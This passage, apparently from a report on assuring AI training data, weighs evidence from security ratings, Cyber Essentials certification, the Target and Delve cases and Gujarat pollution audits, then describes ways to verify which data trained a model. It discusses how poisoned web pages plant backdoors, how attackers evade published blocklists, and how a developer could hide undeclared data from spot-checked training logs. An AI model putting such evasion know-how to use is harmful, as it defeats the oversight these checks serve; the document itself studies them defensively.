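At one threshold, the program flagged 90% of the organizations that later had an incident, with a 10% false alarm rate. At a stricter one, it flagged 88%, with a 4% false alarm rate. The likelihood ratios are 9 and 22, so a flag was more informative than any of the warning signs for recalls of AI medical devices.

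Even so, most flags would be false alarms. The researchers divided the internet's registered addresses into about 2.9 million networks. If 1,000 of these had a reported incident in a year, the stricter threshold would flag 880 of them and about 116,000 others. Fewer than 1% of the flagged networks would have a reported incident, though the share with any incident would be higher because many go unreported. An insurer could use such a score to set prices, but a customer could not sensibly treat a flag as proof of bad security.

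The choice of comparison group may also have made incidents easier to forecast. Public databases probably cover well-known organizations better than obscure ones, whereas the team drew its comparison networks at random from all those registered. Network size alone forecast incidents better than the five signs of mismanagement did, perhaps partly because of this difference. Some of the measured networks also did not belong to the victim. When someone defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, the researchers measured the whole network of the city's hosting company because they could not separate the city's part of it.

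Later researchers who used 1,386 details of server configuration, but no blacklists, got weaker results. Their program distinguished breached organizations from others with about 73% accuracy and a false alarm rate of about 25%. They chose their comparison groups differently from the earlier researchers, so the results are not directly comparable.

### Signs of mismanagement

The five signs of mismanagement, used alone, predicted incidents worse than any other group of features. But when the program had all 258 features, they were the most important group, with 32% of the total importance score, compared with 30% for the raw blacklist counts and 26% for the 60-day summaries.

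An invented example shows how a sign can be weak alone but useful in combination with another. Suppose that one network in ten sends out a lot of malicious traffic. Among the other nine, 1% have a breach each year, whether or not their servers are misconfigured. Among the networks with malicious traffic, 2% of the well-configured ones and 10% of the misconfigured ones have a breach. The overall breach rates would then be 1.1% for well-configured networks and 1.9% for misconfigured ones, a difference of only 0.8 percentage points, but looking at both configuration and traffic would identify the group with a 10% rate.

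A filtering audit could be similarly useful to an assessor who also has test results for the model, even if the audit alone predicts little. Liu and colleagues' study does not establish this, because it included no audits or certificates. Importance scores are also only a rough guide. Retraining the program without the five signs and measuring how much worse it performed would be a more direct check.

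The study also does not compare process evidence with behavioral evidence. A tester can observe a badly configured mail server in a working system, but it matters mainly as evidence of how people run that system. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the five signs is necessarily a weakness that an attacker would use, but say each suggests that nobody has the policies or tools to find such errors.

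Features that captured change over time, such as how long malicious traffic persisted, were about twice as important as those that captured the amount of traffic. The researchers took this to suggest that how quickly an organization cleans up is a better indicator of its risk than the size of the problem. A Larkfield customer could apply the same idea by recording how long the company takes to fix a reported leak. It is not known whether response times predict training data failures, because nobody has the register needed to test this.

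### Cyber Essentials and the 92% claim

The best-known claim that a security certificate prevents failures comes from Cyber Essentials, a scheme the British government launched in 2014. It requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malware and prompt security updates. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the government body behind the scheme. Writing for the NCSC in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W says that the list came from investigations of attacks on several large organizations, and that one or more of the controls would have stopped each attack.

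In October 2024 the UK cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said the government could now "prove" that its Cyber Essentials certification scheme improves security. Her speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, cited insurance data showing that certified organizations were 92% less likely to make a claim than those without the certificate.

IASME, the company that runs the scheme, had published the figure a month earlier in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024). Anne W attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate. The UK government's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) repeats it, citing in a footnote quarterly statistics on certificates and the NCSC's web page on the scheme. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* also repeats it without explaining how it was calculated. None of these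 sources, including those in the footnote, gives the number of policyholders or claims.

The sources word the 92% figure in two ways. IASME refers to "92% fewer" insurance claims, while Clark and Anne W say that certified organizations are 92% less likely to claim. The first wording could reflect only a difference in group size. If 1,000 certified and 12,500 uncertified organizations claimed at the same rate, the certified ones would make 92% fewer claims. The second wording suggests that the insurer compared rates, which would avoid this error, but only the underlying numbers could confirm it.

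Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites an earlier NCSC figure that certified organizations made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified organizations with the same policy. Comparing organizations with the same policy is sensible because policies differ in what they cover, but it does not make the two groups alike.

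The number of claims could also be small. If certified policyholders made two claims and an uncertified group of the same size made 25, that would be a 92% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 99%.

### How much selection could explain

Organizations that seek a certificate may already be more careful than others. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 organizations held one in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. The certified group could therefore be very unusual.

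Suppose careless firms make ten times as many claims as careful ones, and 90% of certified firms are careful, compared with 30% of the others. Selection alone would then make the certified group's claim rate 74% lower. If the certificate also halved each certified firm's claims, the difference would grow to 87%. Selection would have to be extreme to produce the whole 92% by itself, but strong selection and a modest real effect could together come close.

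However, 35% of certified organizations in Pye Tait Consulting's survey said they first obtained the certificate mainly because government contracts required it. These organizations may be no more careful than others, which would weaken the selection effect, although firms that win government contracts may differ in other ways.

Insurance claims are also an imperfect record of breaches. The free policy covers only £25,000 and is open only to organizations with turnover under £20 million, so the claims data may be of little use for assessing large companies. Some firms told Pye Tait Consulting that they had better insurance elsewhere, and they might claim on that instead after a serious breach. Firms might also forget they have insurance that they got for free. Both would lower the number of claims without reducing the number of breaches.

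Another bias runs in the opposite direction. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviewed the same organizations repeatedly and found that those with a harmful incident were more likely to have improved their adherence to all five controls by the next interview. A survey that compared organizations at a single date would find many recent victims among those with good controls. The controls could then look useless or even harmful, when the breaches had prompted organizations to adopt them.

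The evidence that the controls can work is stronger than the evidence that the certificate does. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 analysis in which the five controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. A 2019 study looked at 137 vulnerabilities affecting at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls fully mitigated 69% and partly mitigated another 29%.

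These studies come close to validation in the food safety sense, but they do not measure how often certified firms apply the controls properly. They also count vulnerabilities rather than breaches, and an intruder may need only one vulnerability to get in.

The evaluation's own surveys add little evidence on this question. They compared 606 current or former certificate holders with 516 organizations that had never held a certificate, but the evaluation could not match similar organizations in the two groups and relied partly on certifiers to pass the survey to their own clients. Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But organizations that had never held a certificate were about as confident in their security as those that had, so confidence is a poor measure of safety.

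Among organizations that used the scheme to manage their suppliers' risks, 8% told evaluators that incidents had fallen, 35% said they had not and 57% could not tell. The 92% figure may still help an insurer predict claims from similar small businesses, but it is not a credible estimate of how many breaches the certificate prevents.

### Does testing add anything?

Comparing the two levels of Cyber Essentials could show what independent testing adds. At the basic level, an organization assesses itself, a senior person signs the answers and a certifier reviews them. Cyber Essentials Plus requires the same five controls, but an independent tester also checks a sample of the organization's systems. This comparison would show the effect of testing more clearly than comparing certified organizations with uncertified ones, because all the organizations in it had sought a certificate.

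In the year to June 2025, certifiers issued 38,591 certificates at the basic level and 12,477 at the Plus level, enough to make a comparison of claims at the two levels worth trying. The published claims figures do not separate the levels, but the insurer could. It should preferably compare firms of similar size and type, though those that pay for testing may still be more careful.

The only outcome figure for Plus comes from St. James's Place, a British wealth manager that requires Plus throughout its network of partner firms. IASME quotes the company as reporting a fall of about 80% in security incidents. The company credits "best practise" as well as the controls, and gives no comparison group. Companies often tighten security after a bad period, and incidents may then fall even without the changes. In the government's repeated survey, 34% of organizations with a harmful incident reported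 only a harmless one at the next interview. The government notes that this could mean better defenses or a less serious attack.

Pye Tait Consulting also found that organizations with a management-system certificate can lack specific controls. Of 53 organizations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, and some of these organizations may have chosen other safeguards that work just as well. Still, a customer who needs to know whether a supplier installs security updates promptly should ask the supplier instead of relying on an ISO certificate.

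An assessor at Larkfield should likewise ask directly whether the filter ran on purchased archives as well as web pages. A tester's sample of the filtered data would be better evidence than Larkfield's own answer.

### Target's certificate

Retailers that accept payment cards must meet a security standard set by the card industry. After a breach at the American retailer Target, Gregg Steinhafel, then its chief executive, said the company had been certified as meeting the standard in September 2013. Intruders began stealing card data in late November that year and took about 40 million card numbers.

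The attackers got into Target's network through one of its contractors. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company without a secure policy for its vendors may have other weaknesses that an outsider could detect. Their program gave Target a score of 0.84, just below the example threshold of 0.85, so the program would not have flagged the company. The researchers counted the Target breach among the top five of 2014, and the program would have flagged the other four. One of these was at JP Morgan Chase, where the flagged network belonged to a hosting service the bank used.

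Neither the certificate nor the outside measurement identified Target as high-risk, but its score on the outside measurement was close to the high-risk range. One case cannot establish which method is better, particularly since most large retailers needed the same certificate and many never had such a breach.

The certificate may have failed because the assessor overlooked faults, because Target's security deteriorated within two months, or because the standard did not cover the weaknesses the intruders used. These explanations call for different remedies. An evaluation of the standard's predictive validity would have to use the original September result, even if the card industry later decided that Target must have stopped complying.

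### The accusations against Delve

A company may also get a certificate without the required checks being done. Delve, an American startup, sold automated help with security compliance. In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company fabricated evidence of compliance, wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that rubber-stamped the reports, and skipped major requirements while telling customers they were fully compliant.

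The accusation rested partly on a leaked spreadsheet of customers' draft reports. ComplianceHub, a compliance website, reported that 493 or 494 SOC 2 reports had leaked and described them as essentially identical. Delve disputed the allegations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

That reply is a reasonable explanation for the similar wording. Honest auditors also reuse standard descriptions of controls, so similar text is only weak evidence of fraud, and draft reports may change before an auditor signs them. But a template cannot explain fabricated evidence, if there was any. An investigator could test the accusation of fabrication by picking some controls from a report and asking the customer for the original records, such as board minutes or the log of a security update.

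If the allegations are true, Delve's reports were worthless as evidence about security, because careful and careless customers would have received the same result. Some customers may not have known this when they passed the reports on to their own clients. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be legally liable. The case also suggests that anyone who receives a certificate about training data could ask how often the assessor fails anyone.

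### Attackers who read the standard

The Cyber Essentials scheme has kept the same basic list of controls since 2014, even though attackers can read it. Anne W explains that even sophisticated attackers still exploit basic weaknesses. The designers also chose a limited goal. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* says they judged each proposed control by whether it would help against internet attacks that use publicly known tools. Pye Tait Consulting notes that the scheme does not address more advanced, targeted attacks.

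Publishing a control does not necessarily weaken it. Once a company has installed a security update, attackers can no longer exploit the old flaw, even if they know about the update. A control that recognizes bad items by their appearance is easier to evade, because attackers can change the appearance. Malware scanners have this weakness, and so do most filters for training data. An attacker with a copy of Larkfield's blocklist could rewrite poisoned documents to avoid every listed term.

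Larkfield could safely publish a rule that only six named employees may add fine-tuning data, because knowing the rule does not give an outsider access. It would have more reason to keep its blocklist and exact thresholds confidential. That secrecy would make the filter harder for outsiders to evaluate, so Larkfield would need to show the details to an assessor it trusted.

An assessor can also make the checks less predictable. Suppose there are ten ways to get poison into Larkfield's data, and an auditor always examines the same eight. An attacker who picks a route at random has an 80% chance of choosing one the auditor examines, but an attacker who has read the audit plan can use one of the other two. If the auditor secretly picks eight of the ten at random before each audit, both attackers face an 80% chance of having their route examined. This requires an auditor who can check all ten,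 and it doesn't cover routes nobody has thought of.

The organizations under assessment can adapt too. Untrusted website certificates were the most informative single sign of mismanagement in Liu and colleagues' study. If insurers charged companies more for having untrusted certificates, a badly run company could replace them in an afternoon and change nothing else. Certificates would then predict breaches less well. Liu and colleagues tested their program against false incident labels in the training data and found little or no loss of accuracy, but they did not test it against organizations that fix only what the program measures.

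A published benchmark for poisoned data would have the same problem. Developers could adjust their filters until the filters caught every example in it, and attackers could avoid anything resembling those examples. An assessor could slow this down by publishing the kinds of fault the test covers, keeping the examples secret, and replacing them after each use. If the filters caught a smaller share of newly written examples, that would be an early warning that the old score no longer meant much.

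## Making process evidence harder to falsify: auditors, access and verifiable records

Good test examples help little if the auditor misreports the results. Even an honest auditor can check the wrong data if Larkfield keeps an accurate log for one dataset and trains the released model on another. Economists have tested a remedy for false reports in a randomized trial, and computer scientists are developing ways to link training records to a particular model.

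### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. As in most auditing, the factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

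Under the existing rules, auditors could lose their certification for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Rotation may reduce the familiarity that seems to weaken inspections of medical device plants, but it had not made these audits reliable.

The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions to a new system for two years. Each factory in the new system had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat $900. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund paid $1,050 per audit to the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements and $700 to the least accurate.

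The researchers had the colleges take repeat measurements at some factories under the old system too, so they could compare the auditors' reports with a second reading in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, by repeat measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, by auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
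| Chance that a reading reported as legal was a violation | 34% | 8% |

The last two rows are calculated from the study's results, assuming that auditors never reported a legal reading as a violation. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

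Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the limit, where the readings were less likely to attract attention. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but repeat measurements found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. The new system reduced this clustering but did not eliminate it.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. The fall was concentrated among the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator penalized factories. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was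 less than 1.5 times the limit. A few extreme readings also account for part of the average fall, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap those readings.

The trial tested the changes together, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period factories or auditors might find ways to influence the colleges. Under both systems, roughly three in ten factories filed no audit in a given year. Better auditors cannot solve the problem of missing filings, which also affects the training data summaries required by the AI Act.

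### What an AI regulator could copy

A regulator could assign Larkfield an auditor at random, pay the auditor from a levy on all developers, and send a second team to repeat a fifth of the measurements. The second team could run the same labeled documents through the filter and check whether the catch rate was the same. The visit should be unannounced, unlike the audit at Jensen Farms. But repetition would be a poor check on a judgment such as "the filtering policy is adequate", because two honest auditors might disagree. Paying auditors for accuracy also requires something that two teams can measure.

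The supply of auditors is a serious obstacle. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms in the trial's first year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it needed. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, write that general-purpose AI lacks widely recognized standards for outside assessments, and they want national authorities to accredit evaluators. If only three firms were qualified to audit Larkfield, random assignment would soon give it the same auditor again. The firms might also be lenient with Larkfield, hoping to win other work from it.

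Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need a long time to learn a client's books. Auditors would probably need a long time to learn training data too, but longer assignments would make the familiarity problem worse.

Developers also control what auditors can access. A pollution inspector can take a sample from a chimney or a drain, but Larkfield decides which servers and logs an auditor sees. Tlaie and Farrell report that outside evaluators mostly get black-box access, and that remote evaluation with deeper access could expose a model to theft. They consider on-site evaluation preferable but not yet feasible. Still, the law can require deeper access. They cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code and relevant data, and the EU's medical device rules, under which assessors often review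 training data.

Developers would probably resist losing the right to choose their auditors. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired the auditor. An AI regulator could start with repeat measurements, which would let developers keep that right. The trial provides only tentative evidence that repeat measurements would work without the other changes. Audit firms whose readings the colleges had recently repeated reported more accurately at factories still under the old system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

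### Proving which data trained a model

An honest auditor can still be given the wrong records. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a "proof of training data" to prevent this. It uses hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters a single character of the original. At Larkfield it would work as follows:

1. Before training, Larkfield hashes every document and combines the hashes into a seed, a number that determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents.
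2. During training, it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals.
3. Afterward, it gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed, the starting weights and the document order, and checks that the last checkpoint is the released model.
5. For each segment of training between two checkpoints, the verifier tests a sample of documents for signs that the model had just learned from them, and looks for unusually large changes in the weights.
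6. The verifier retrains any suspicious segments, plus a few chosen at random, and compares the resulting weights with Larkfield's.

Without the seed, Larkfield could invent a false training history that ends in the right model, for example by starting from weights close to the finished ones or by writing documents designed to push the weights in a chosen direction. With the seed, any change to the false dataset also changes the starting weights and the order of the documents, which makes such a history very hard to construct.

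The test in step 5 relies on a short-lived memory effect. Let L(d, W) be the loss of a model with weights W on document d, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. The verifier calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on documents held out of training − L(d, W)

M is usually highest just after the model has trained on d and then fades. If Larkfield claims to have used certain documents between the eighth and ninth checkpoints, their average M should peak at the ninth. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this check exposed checkpoints that the researchers had made up. A related test could detect when they had skipped as little as 5% of the declared documents.

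Without retraining, these tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the training run, because the verifier calculates about four losses for every 100 documents and each loss takes a third as much compute as training on a document. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so each one the verifier retrained would add another 5.6%.

Secret additions are much harder to detect than omissions, because the verifier cannot test documents it does not know about. Retraining a segment can reveal them, but the verifier has to choose the right segment. If Larkfield hid extra data in one of 18 segments and the verifier retrained two at random, the chance of finding it would be 11%. Large additions cause a visible jump in the weights, as Choi and colleagues found when they added 5% of computer code to a segment of web text. Small additions may look like ordinary variation, because retraining never reproduces the weights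 exactly. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. It would probably miss the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data are not known in advance. The verifier needs suitable hardware and access to Larkfield's confidential data and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, suggests rerunning parts of the training in a data center that both sides trust.

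### Logging every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that is better at catching additions. A program runs alongside training and records every update to the model. Each entry contains a hash of the documents used and compressed fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. It also contains a hash of the previous entry, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain.

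Once the developer has committed to an update, a random draw decides whether the program repeats it from the declared documents and compares the results. In the experiments it repeated 1% of updates. If Larkfield used undeclared data in k updates, the chance that it would escape every check is

(1 − 0.01)^k

With 300 such updates, the chance of detection is 95%. If Larkfield secretly added 250 poisoned documents, each in a different update, the chance would be 92%. If it put them all in one update, the chance would fall to 1%, though a concentrated dose might not plant a lasting backdoor. Liu and Sharma detected harmful amounts of undeclared data almost every time, but they spread the data evenly in their tests, so their result may not hold when it is concentrated.

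Logging increased training time by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion weights, the largest tested. A verifier can also check whether a particular passage was in the training data. The system looks for exact sequences of tokens, so an author could find out whether Larkfield had used a chapter, but not whether it had used a thorough paraphrase.

The developer controls the computers, which is a weakness because the fast version of the system relies on the assumption that the developer cannot forge or modify a scrambled program. Liu and Sharma built the system for a public leaderboard of research models, where that assumption may be enough. A company hiding its use of stolen data would have much more reason to attack the program.

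### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof could remove much of this need for trust, because it lets a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved. But proving every step of training is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition model. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take more than six months, even if each step were no harder to prove than one for the image model.

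Researchers have reduced the computation needed for cryptographic proofs of training by limiting what they prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to authorized datasets without proving every training step.

Liang and colleagues' method verifies a finished model's test results, not its training. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how the model scored on them. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. The procedure prevents a developer from testing one model and claiming the result for another, or from adjusting the model after seeing the test. It makes behavioral evidence harder to falsify, but does not prove which data the developer used for training.

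Secure hardware is another option. *Atlas* (2025) uses protected areas of a computer to help verify its records of how a developer built a model. It leaves support for training across many machines, which large models need, to future work.

### Searching private data without seeing them

When a log proves which dataset trained the model, someone still has to look for dangerous material in it. Larkfield may refuse to hand the data over because it contains private information or trade secrets. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a way for an outsider to search a dataset without reading it. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the method with the AI research group EleutherAI, which hosted a private training set of more than 200,000 documents.

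The outside evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real data, wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on the real documents and inspected the results. It sent the evaluator a summary but not the documents.

The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless biological agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones: a soil bacterium, influenza, and the common respiratory virus RSV. Most of the dataset was ordinary web text, but the UK AI Safety Institute had supplied documents about these agents. The program scored documents by how often they used a search term, giving more weight to rare terms.

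| Search term | Catch rate | Share of returned documents that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (the soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" | 60% | 11% |
| "influenza" | 57% | 21% |

OpenMined suggests that "subtilis" did best because the name is written in fewer ways. Many of the missed documents were about products and laboratory reagents. A search by meaning might have found more of them, but the project did not test one.

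OpenMined says the search aimed only to find out whether the dataset mentioned the agents, not to find every document that did. That is easier, but the answer may not be very useful, because almost any large collection of web pages mentions influenza. If a dangerous method were described in only one document, a search that finds 57% of relevant documents would have a 43% chance of missing it.

The team could also calculate the catch rates only because it knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator at Larkfield would not know this and would first have to measure the search program's catch rates on other data, as OpenMined recommends.

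The demonstration involved a willing partner and a dataset that was tiny by commercial standards. A less willing developer could reject awkward searches, hold back bad results, or run the search on a cleaner dataset. OpenMined leaves for future work the problem of proving that the search used the promised data. If Larkfield published a hash of its whole dataset before training, a training log could tie that hash to the model, and the search software could check that it was reading the same data. The software would also need protection against tampering.

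### Harmful data that nobody recognizes

Suppose Larkfield has an honest auditor, a complete log and a dataset that outsiders can search. An attacker has planted 250 poisoned pages on the public web, and Larkfield's crawler has copied them. Larkfield lists the pages among its training data because it doesn't know they are poisoned. The resulting model has a backdoor, but the record is entirely accurate, so every hash matches and every repeated update gives the right weights. A search for known dangerous terms also finds nothing.

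The same could happen with lists of numbers that pass on a trait from the model that generated them. An assessor could identify the lists from a verified log, but would have no reason to object to them without knowing about the trait.

An assessor also cannot work out a model's behavior from its data alone. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, points out that the same dataset can produce a hiring system that discriminates or one that does not, depending on how the developer uses it. A full training log removes that ambiguity because it also records the training procedure, but the assessor still has to test the resulting model to learn how it behaves.
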